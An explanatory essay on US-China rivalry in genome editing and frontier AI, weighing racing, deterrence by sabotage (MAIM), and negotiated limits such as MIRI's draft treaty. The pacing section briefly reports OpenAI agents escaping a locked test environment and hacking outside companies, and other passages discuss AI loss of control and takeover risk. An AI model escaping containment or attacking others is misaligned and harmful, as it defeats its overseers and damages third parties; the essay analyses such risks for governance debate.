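# Great-power competition over genome editing and AI, and whether China's programmes can be constrained by negotiation

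## Genome editing, AI and what it means to constrain a national programme

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both have large biotechnology industries. Officials in both countries treat the two fields as sources of national power, and each side worries about what the other would do with a lead. Observers disagree over whether negotiation could limit what China does with human genome editing or advanced AI, and over what the United States would have to accept in return.

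Jamie Metzl, an American writer who once worked at the US National Security Council, raised the genetic half of the question in *The designer baby debate could start a war*, a 2019 excerpt from the book *Hacking Darwin*. Metzl asked readers to imagine leading a country that has renounced embryo selection and the genetic alteration of human eggs, sperm and embryos, while other countries continue. Against a weak country, the leader has many tools, from persuasion to invasion. Metzl then asked what would happen if the United States had opted out and China continued. Metzl gave no answer, and asked only whether the two would use as much force over the future of the species as they now threaten over a few reefs in the South China Sea.

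The scenario only partly fits 2026. The United States has not opted out, and American laboratories reported the year's most precise embryo editing. In AI the roles are reversed, with American companies ahead, and any limit would have to be acceptable to China while it is behind.

### Editing genomes and choosing embryos

A human genome consists of about three billion chemical letters, of four kinds, and contains some 20,000 genes. Genome editing means making a chosen change at a chosen place in the DNA of a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs a short guide molecule with a cutting protein. The guide sticks to a stretch of DNA that matches its sequence, and the protein cuts both strands there. The cell then repairs the break, often dropping or adding a few letters, which disables the gene. If researchers supply a template, the cell sometimes copies the new sequence in. The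 tool can also cut similar sequences elsewhere in the genome, and a faulty repair can delete a long stretch of DNA.

Base editing, a later form of the technique, changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. The guide finds the place in the same way, but an enzyme attached to the protein chemically converts the letter, for instance from C to T. Leaving out the full cut avoids many of the botched repairs. This is important for embryos because testing every cell would destroy the embryo, whereas a laboratory that edits a patient's blood cells can test them before a doctor puts them back.

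Somatic editing alters a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. The first CRISPR treatment that American regulators approved, for sickle cell disease in 2023, is somatic. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and return them. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, alters eggs, sperm or embryos that are then used for a pregnancy, so the change passes to later generations. Experiments on embryos that stay in the laboratory use the same methods, but no one inherits the change.

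Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without changing their DNA. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), removes a few cells from each, reads their DNA, and lets the parents choose which embryo to transfer. Clinics have long used the method to avoid single-gene diseases. Some now also use polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Selection is limited to the combinations of the parents' genes present in the available embryos, whereas editing could in principle add a variant that neither parent carries.

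### Treatment, enhancement and weapons

Talk of a genome-editing race tends to mix up medical treatment, human enhancement and biological weapons. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2025), an advisory body that Congress created, moves from biological weapons to human enhancement within two paragraphs of *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* The passage begins with a Soviet programme that by 1987 was making more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year, then turns to engineered germs of untraceable origin, and then to adversaries who edit or select people for intelligence, speed and strength.

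Bioweapons, medical treatment and enhancement are different problems. A germ weapon requires no change to anyone's genome, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans it. Few governments oppose medical treatment, and the arguments among them are mostly about its safety and price. Enhancement, a genetic change meant to raise an ability above the ordinary, would benefit the person who has it and perhaps disadvantage those who do not. No worldwide treaty prohibits it. The rivalry over human genome editing is mainly about treatment and enhancement. Bioweapons are discussed chiefly as a comparison, because states have tried to control them for so long.

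The line between treatment and enhancement is blurred. The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, who in 2018 produced the first babies known to have come from edited embryos, said he aimed to make them resistant to HIV. By the usual definition this is disease prevention, but it can also be seen as an enhancement because very few people are born with such resistance.

### Frontier AI, compute and open weights

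Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does well at predicting text and solving problems. This takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Running the finished model also takes compute, and a company or army needs more chips to run more copies at once.

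An AI developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as the leading American companies do with their best models, or it can publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify the open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation points out in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who run a model themselves can also get round the developer's safeguards. Publication is hard to reverse by negotiation, because a government can tell a company to stop releasing models but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

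Both AI and genome editing are dual use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. An AI model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help people fix it or exploit it.

### Where the two countries stand

American companies have the strongest public AI models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of each open-weight model, which anyone can download, by finding the first day a public proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore trails in AI overall but leads in open-weight models.

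Other measurements put China further behind. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found a lag of about eight months. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, a gap of roughly six months. These figures are not good evidence of a trend, because they come from different models and different tests.

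The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a test that CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, the scores were 42% and 78%. The gap may be narrower on the public test partly because strong models bunch together near the top of an older test. But a developer can also tune a model to problems it has seen, which a private test guards against better. "Some months behind" is a fair summary of the public models, but it leaves out any that laboratories in either country have built and not released.

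The gap in compute is much wider. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So although a Chinese laboratory can publish a model that matches the best American model of three months earlier, China has the chips to run far fewer copies of it than the United States could.

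China has gained quickly on the United States in biotechnology. According to the commission on biotechnology, researchers in the United States published 45% of the world's most highly cited papers in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to do new things, in 2010, while researchers in China published 13%. By 2023 the Chinese share had risen to 60% and the American share had fallen to 7%. Companies based in China launched 3% of clinical trials by drug companies in 2013 and 28% in 2023. The market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew a hundredfold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion, second only to that of American firms. The United States still had more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country.

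The commission was arguing that America must win a race, so it had reason to choose alarming figures. None of the figures is more recent than 2023 and, more basically, none counts work on human embryos. They are good evidence that China has the scientists, laboratories and companies for advanced genetic medicine, but they do little to show whether anyone there is using these resources to alter future generations.

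### What China's plans name as goals

Chinese leaders publish many of their goals. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government has officially classed biotechnology as a "strategic emerging industry" since 2011. The current statement of priorities is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature approved on 12 March 2026, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the present wave of AI began and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

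MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported the plan's widely quoted pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, instead uses the words "unconventional measures" and applies them to integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China now buys most of these from other countries. The phrase expresses a fear of dependence at least as much as a wish to dominate, though the planners also want China to lead or share the lead in more fields of science.

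The planners' goals for AI include high-performance chips, more efficient training and research on making models interpretable. They promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". But they give most of the space to "AI+", an initiative to spread existing AI through factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices. In a section on risk, they commit to security assessments, early warning and emergency response, and propose a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A foreign negotiator could find both a competitor's ambitions and some openings for talks in this text.

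Gene editing has one line in the list of frontier sciences, next to precise molecular delivery, cell programming and organ manufacture. That line does not specify patients, crops or embryos. It commits the state to research on a technique, not to a programme to edit children. Elsewhere, the EUCLERA text promises faster development of cell and gene therapies.

American readers of the plan also worry that civilian research will end up with the military. The plan includes a "green channel" for putting scientific advances to military use, and CRS interprets its list of favoured industries as reflecting both civilian and military priorities. The Pentagon also buys from American AI companies, so the two countries differ more in how closely the state directs the transfer of civilian technology to the military than in whether it happens.

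### Forms of restraint

Constraining a national programme means getting a state to do less of something than it otherwise would, or to do it more slowly. The word "programme" can mislead because it suggests work that a ministry directs, as it would a weapons laboratory. Z.ai, by contrast, is a company founded by Tsinghua University researchers and now listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and embryo editing, where it happens, is done by scientists and clinics. If Beijing or Washington agreed to limit either technology, it would be promising to control people who mostly do not work for it.

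Restraint can take several forms, here in rough order from weakest to strongest.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' norm | Researchers agree not to do certain work, and those who break ranks lose standing | The pause on some gene-splicing experiments that leading biologists called for in 1974 |
| National law | A government forbids or licenses the work within its borders | British law, which bars clinics from implanting embryos with edited nuclear DNA |
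| Confidence-building measure | Governments exchange information or keep a channel open, without limiting what either can do | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Treaty without verification | Governments promise to respect a limit but set up no system for checking | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 |
| Treaty with verification | The promise comes with agreed means of checking, such as declarations and inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 |
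| Coercion by denial | One state withholds or destroys what another needs, whether or not the other agrees | US export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips to China |

The forms are ordered by how much each depends on the goodwill of those it restrains, but real cases do not always fit this order. A national law backed by police and courts may well stop more than an unverified treaty. Norms are fragile. He Jiankui went ahead in 2018 even though the international scientific community, in the commission's words, "had called for a pause" on such work.

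Confidence-building measures and both kinds of treaty count as negotiation because two governments have to agree on them. A norm set by scientists does not count, even when the scientists come from rival countries, though it can help later negotiations by settling what a limit should cover. A national law that a government passes for its own reasons does not count either, but it becomes part of a negotiation if one state offers it in exchange for a similar law elsewhere. Most treaties on technology would also need national laws to apply their limits to private companies and clinics.

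Denial is not negotiation either, because it does not need the other side's consent. A state can still use it in bargaining by offering to lift its export controls as part of a deal. But denial is not reciprocal. Chip controls place no limits on American laboratories, whereas an American negotiator who proposes a cap on Chinese AI models should expect China to ask for one on American models, which are more capable.

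## The case for staying ahead of China

Not proposing a cap would avoid that request. Supporters of this approach want the United States to keep its lead in AI and gain one in biotechnology. They argue that both technologies give power to the states that master them, that China's government will pursue them under weaker ethical limits than Western governments accept, and that it will not keep a promise that reduces its power. They conclude that the safe course is to stay ahead, deny China the inputs it needs most, and negotiate, if at all, from a position of strength.

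### The premises

In *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*, the congressional commission on biotechnology describes several kinds of national power. Armies could carry synthetic blood that needs no refrigeration, and make fuel, food and medicine where they need them. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more immediate concern. An industry group found in 2024 that 79% of the American biopharmaceutical companies it surveyed relied on Chinese contractors for manufacturing, which could give Beijing leverage in a dispute. None of this involves altering children, and the commission treats people edited for intelligence or strength as hypothetical.

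The claim is stronger for AI, because a lead could produce a larger one. If AI systems take over the design of better AI systems, a country that is a few months ahead when this begins might greatly extend its lead before anyone else could respond. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

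*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out the rest of the argument in full. CNAS calls China's AI safety culture deficient despite the government's regulations, and suggests that spreading American AI abroad may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. It rates the prospects for cooperation as low on military AI and bioethics, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. It argues that even near-equality would be dangerous, because two evenly matched rivals would probably undercut each other's standards. CNAS therefore wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority".

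To support the premise that China would break its promises, the commission points out that Beijing withheld information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One episode is weak evidence for how China would treat a promise about AI or embryos, particularly one that inspectors could check.

By the same argument, a Chinese official who thought AI decisive and distrusted American promises would conclude that China must not stay behind. Distrust is enough to make each side want the lead, however their ethics differ.

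### Drexel on human genetics

Bill Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (2025), an essay in The New Atlantis, applies the argument to the human genome. Drexel expects AI to bring about widespread genetic engineering, which he considers a more immediate threat than superhuman machines.

Most traits depend on many genes acting together, in patterns too complicated for people to work out unaided. Drexel compares the genome to a language in which scientists know the alphabet and some of the words, but not the grammar. AI models learn human languages by finding patterns in huge amounts of text, and could in principle do the same with DNA. Drexel's main example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, the chip company Nvidia and others released in February 2025. They trained it on almost 9 trillion letters of DNA from a wide range of organisms. The model has shown promise in predicting which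 of a person's mutations are likely to contribute to diseases such as cancer, and it can also generate new DNA sequences. Biologists are also starting to use AI to design CRISPR proteins that cut in the wrong place less often.

Drexel thinks embryo selection combined with in vitro gametogenesis is more likely to come first than embryo editing, which would still be delicate and expensive. In vitro gametogenesis turns skin or other ordinary cells into eggs and sperm, and scientists have already used it to produce healthy mice. If it worked in people, parents could choose among a vast number of embryos, and AI could make the predictions used to rank them more accurate. A treaty that banned only heritable editing would not cover this approach.

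Drexel argues that China is competitive in talent and ahead in data. Engineers trained almost entirely in China built DeepSeek's R1 model. Western privacy laws make large genetic databases hard to build, and those that exist tend to be open to researchers abroad. China collects genetic data on its own citizens, particularly Uyghurs, and on millions of women around the world who take Chinese-made prenatal tests. Drexel also believes China is willing to use what it learns, and cites a Chinese experiment that put a human brain-development gene into monkeys and official talk of improving "population quality".

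The last step is that whoever develops these abilities first will shape what everyone else accepts. This is the weakest step, and Drexel gives it little support. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, created the first gene-edited babies, which led to an international backlash and a prison sentence for him. A company selling a safe and popular service might have more influence. But the two companies Drexel names as offering to screen embryos for psychiatric risks or intelligence, Orchid Health and Heliospect Genomics, are American.

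Denying China the key inputs would also be difficult in this field. Drexel concedes that American controls on advanced chips do little to hold back genomic AI, and much of the data is already in China. The commission wants export controls on some biotechnology equipment and limits on American investment in certain Chinese firms. But it warns that suppliers of the technology are spread around the world, so the controls would have to be narrow and flexible.

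Drexel strongly supports staying ahead, but ends with a diplomatic proposal for writing some rules early. The United States could try a "preemptive" political declaration on biotechnology, modelled on one that the State Department launched for military AI. Governments publicly endorse the principles in such a declaration without binding themselves in law, so Washington could begin without China. Drexel adds that Americans would first have to decide, and quickly, what they find acceptable. CNAS also recommends a declaration, for AI in biotechnology, despite its low expectations of Beijing.

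### Slowing down and catching up

In AI, where the United States already leads, the argument is usually that slowing down would let China catch up. The dispute became urgent in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

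President Donald Trump answered the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China. He added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he also thought winning would help to address the technology's risks. A week later, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Trump resisted a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up.

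David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed the call on different grounds. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei was seeking rules to protect established companies from newer rivals. Sacks wrote on 13 September that companies frightened by their own models could slow down by themselves, and should stop pretending they need "anyone else's permission". This is hard to reconcile with the warning about China, because if a slowdown helps China, it does so whether the companies choose it or the government orders it.

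Garekar describes Congress as divided over AI rules and under growing pressure to act, but two advisory commissions that Congress created have argued for racing. One, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the proposal as evidence that many Americans believe a race has already begun. The other, the commission on biotechnology, wrote in 2025 that "we are in a race to win the biotechnology future."

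The warning rests on the size of the American lead. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind. If American laboratories stopped for three months while Chinese ones carried on at the same pace, the lead in public models would be gone. This calculation leaves out America's much larger stock of chips, which a pause would not erase. It also assumes that only one side slows down, whereas Amodei asked for negotiations with China as well.

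Supporters of staying ahead doubt that China would keep to a joint pause. Even if both governments would rather both pause than both race, each may still do best by racing, because it wins if the other pauses and avoids falling behind if the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes this as the critics' case against a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has cited the example of Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The case depends on how governments rank the outcomes. Winning would be worth much less to them if they thought the winner would probably lose control of the AI.

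Amodei shares some of the worry about China. The same September essay asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines out of China, act against smugglers, and curb China's remote use of data centres abroad. These controls would hold China back while American laboratories took more time over safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials in Beijing dismissed the plan. They had an obvious reason to dislike it, since American companies would agree to slow down while Chinese companies would be forced to.

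### The lead as leverage

Other officials see the lead as leverage in negotiations. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would discuss AI guardrails "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", though he added that China had a very advanced AI industry. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Washington would then start from "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world".

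A lead can help a negotiator, because the country in front has things to offer, such as chips, and can threaten to pull further ahead if the talks fail. But other countries can easily distrust rules that the leader writes. CNAS notes that some developing countries already fear that strict safety rules would stop them from making full use of AI, and that Beijing has encouraged this view.

One aim Bessent named was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". China has its own reasons to want that, so an agreement on it would be weak evidence that a lead can win concessions.

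### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different use of strength in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that any major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

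According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most dangerous moment would be an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research without people. The first state to reach this point might gain enough of a lead to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, or it might lose control of what it had built. Other states would fear both outcomes. They could also intervene, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

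The threats would escalate. A government might begin by covertly spoiling a rival's training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre as a last resort. A state that expected this would have a reason not to start recursive AI self-improvement, and perhaps to let foreign inspectors confirm that it had not.

Such threats would restrain the United States as well as China. Deterrence doesn't require trust, but it means giving up the dominance that other supporters of staying ahead seek. Hendrycks and Khoja write that seeking dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Beijing could view the pursuit of the "decisive technical superiority" that CNAS recommends in the same way.

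The main objection comes from *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Deterrence needs a line that nobody can cross unnoticed and a threat that outweighs the gain from crossing it, and the paper finds MAIM lacking in both. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already. Inspectors could help, but a state would need a believable threat to get them admitted, and would need their findings to know when to carry out the threat.

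MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restart training from the last saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. When the possible prize is world dominance, a government may accept some delay. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which brings both sides closer to war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, raises a related problem. A state that abandons its programme under threat loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give in.

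Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September, arguing that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. By most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival, because it would force the rival to spend money on protection, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal the rival's intentions.

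The reply about red lines is only partly convincing, because a laboratory can hand its research over to machines without outsiders knowing, whereas a power grid failure is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly concede the objection about delay. If sabotage only slows a rival, it gives states time to reach an agreement but cannot replace one. They partly accept this, since they present deterrence as a way to push reluctant states towards inspections and enforceable agreements.

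The time may also be short. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that better surveillance and defences could make covert sabotage impossible. States would then have only missile strikes to threaten, and any mistake would be far more dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn that protecting AI projects too heavily could look like an escalation.

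### Trading the lead away

The American lead in AI is useful as leverage only if Washington is willing to give something up. At the White House in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent had cited the American lead in May as a reason to talk, but Trump now treated it as a reason to concede little. The alert system takes no capability away from either country, so Washington gave up none of its lead by agreeing to it.

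The argument's premises make it hard to justify trading the American lead in AI for Chinese concessions. If that lead could become permanent dominance, almost no concession would be worth giving it up for. And if China breaks promises that go against its interests, the United States would be giving up its lead for very little. Washington could wait to negotiate until its lead is larger, but the same objections would apply then, and it would lose its leverage if China caught up in the meantime. Perhaps the easiest deal for an American president to accept is one that slows both countries equally and preserves the gap, but China would have to agree to stay behind.

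## The case for agreeing limits early

Other advocates conclude instead that if a large lead makes a government unwilling to bargain, governments should agree limits before any of them has much to give up. Jamie Metzl applied this reasoning to genetics on 19 June 2008, in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. CRISPR editing did not yet exist, and Metzl recalled in 2026 that many people had thought the subject was science fiction. Metzl told the subcommittee that people looking back in two hundred years would care more about how governments had handled the power to alter human genes than about terrorism, which they would not rank as the era's greatest foreign-policy challenge.

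### Metzl's four options

Metzl expected competition to spread genetic enhancement. Companies and countries already work hard for small advantages over their rivals, and Metzl saw no reason why they would pass up genetic ones. If one country began an aggressive enhancement programme while others banned or limited the practice, the others could respond in four ways. They could do nothing, and accept a weaker position if the enhanced people proved decisively more capable. They could also start their own programmes, force the first country to stop, or try to build global rules for both states and private groups.

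Metzl thought that competitive pressure would make doing nothing untenable, and that joining the competition without agreed standards would start a dangerous arms race. He also thought coercion would destabilise relations between states and probably fail, because scientific knowledge spreads. He therefore considered global rules the least bad choice.

The argument against doing nothing depends on enhancement giving a country a meaningful advantage. If it didn't, other countries would lose little by abstaining. But in his 2019 book, Metzl argued that abstaining might itself be difficult. A country that wanted no altered genes in its population would have to keep out people edited elsewhere and test women who might have gone abroad for treatment. The tests would rarely work without a record of the person's genome from before any editing. Enforcement would take something like a police state,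 so a government that strongly opposed enhancement would have a reason to seek limits that applied everywhere.

### A treaty on the nuclear model

Metzl had few encouraging precedents in 2008. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome was not binding. A Council of Europe convention barred genetic changes intended to be inherited, but only 20 states had ratified it. The United Nations had also tried to negotiate a ban on human cloning. China, Britain and several other countries wanted to ban cloning babies but allow cloning for research, while the United States and the Vatican wanted to ban both. Although both sides opposed cloning babies, they produced only a non-binding declaration. It passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Metzl judged that it had no significant effect.

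Metzl suggested the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 as a better model. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to help them with civilian nuclear energy. In the genetic version, countries with advanced knowledge would share basic science and its benefits with countries that accepted agreed limits. Those limits might include a ban on cloning babies and a rule that any change to an embryo must come with genetic instructions that stop the change from passing to the next generation.

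Each member would write the limits into national law. A committee of scientists and ethicists would report every year on the state of the field in each country, and members would regularly renegotiate the list of forbidden practices as the science changed. A state that tolerated violations would have to end them or face sanctions, possibly including the loss of some shared benefits. Metzl wanted the rules to be very permissive, because the countries with the most to gain from the science would otherwise stay out.

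The sanctions look doubtful on Metzl's own reasoning. If coercion fails because knowledge spreads, a threat to withhold knowledge may fail for the same reason. Such a threat would work best against a country that depended on foreign laboratories. China is a poor candidate because its researchers now publish most of the world's leading papers in synthetic biology.

Metzl raised three objections to the plan. One was that countries should settle their own standards before negotiating with others, to which Metzl replied that the science was moving too fast to wait. Another was that opponents of genetic research would use a treaty, especially an enforceable one, to attack the whole field. Metzl accepted this danger, but expected the need to keep advanced countries on board to restrain these opponents. The cloning talks suggest that the danger is serious, since a dispute over research blocked a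 binding ban on reproductive cloning, which both camps opposed.

Finally, private groups might do the most aggressive work, perhaps on ships in international waters. Metzl answered that agreed standards would help create norms that governments could enforce even there. When a scientist did go ahead in 2018, China imprisoned him. This suggests that the national laws in Metzl's treaty might achieve more than its international sanctions.

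Metzl told the subcommittee that a treaty was premature given the state of the science, and allowed that someone might think of a better approach. *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction*, an extract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, is more urgent. It warns that once one country starts genetic enhancement, others will immediately follow, as in the nuclear race that produced more than 30,000 warheads, and calls for a "Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty".

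By 2019 Metzl publicly doubted that limits could be enforced. He argued that most world leaders agreed climate change was dangerous but had no enforceable treaty against it, so a treaty against a technology that many people wanted would be even harder to achieve. After the birth of the first edited babies, Metzl joined the World Health Organization's expert committee on human genome editing, which drew up a framework for oversight, transparency and international coordination. In 2026 the biologist Dieter Egli and colleagues reported that they had edited human embryos without the major chromosome damage that earlier methods often caused. Metzl responded that governance was advancing only incrementally "while the science races ahead".

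In his 2026 essay, Metzl rejects both unrestricted genetic engineering and permanent prohibition. He now says the time to build institutions has come, but he proposes looser ones than he sketched in 2008. He calls for public debate, national regulation, shared norms and networks for coordinating oversight, but no longer for a treaty with sanctions.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

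A proposal for AI is far more detailed. In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI, the nonprofit that had criticised deterrence by sabotage, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

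Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets its limits low. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, within the bans above | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
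| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The limits on training and on chips work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not easily train a forbidden model.

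Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's limit for new models. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

A limit on computing alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match what once took nine times as many, well beyond R1. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

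An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council's own decisions would need the agreement of all members, and any member could veto proposals from the technical body that runs the system day to day. The technical body's director could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The vetoes would protect each government from the other, but either could make the limits less effective by refusing to lower them as methods improved.

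An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join because of American and Chinese influence, and in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could face economic sanctions. If they still worked towards superintelligence, they could also face action to disrupt their projects. These penalties would be closer to coercion than to negotiation for a country that did not want to join.

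Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would sign an agreement if they came to believe that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would gain nothing by winning the race. It would need its rival to stop, and could reasonably agree to stop its own companies in return. Scher and colleagues do not think either government would have signed in 2025, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough reason to sign. Distrust would remain, so the draft gives each side its own means of checking on the other.

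The sacrifices would be uneven. The draft concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, although American companies would enter the halt with better models and more chips. China would give up the chance to overtake, but would no longer have to fear that America was about to gain an insurmountable lead. An American president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" would consider this a bad deal, and the treaty text cannot change that belief. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding the stricter limits as political support grows.

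### The pacing proposals of 2026

Milder proposals attracted far more support within the industry. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the technical tools and rules needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

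The letter does not name China, referring only to the "intense competitive pressure" that stops each company and country from slowing down alone. But one signatory, OpenAI's Dean Ball, wrote that an agreement need not start out global because the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". Because the letter asked for tools instead of a slowdown, people could sign it without agreeing on when, or whether, anyone should use them. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording badly understated the danger. But asking for tools also demands less of China, which could help develop ways of checking a limit without first accepting one.

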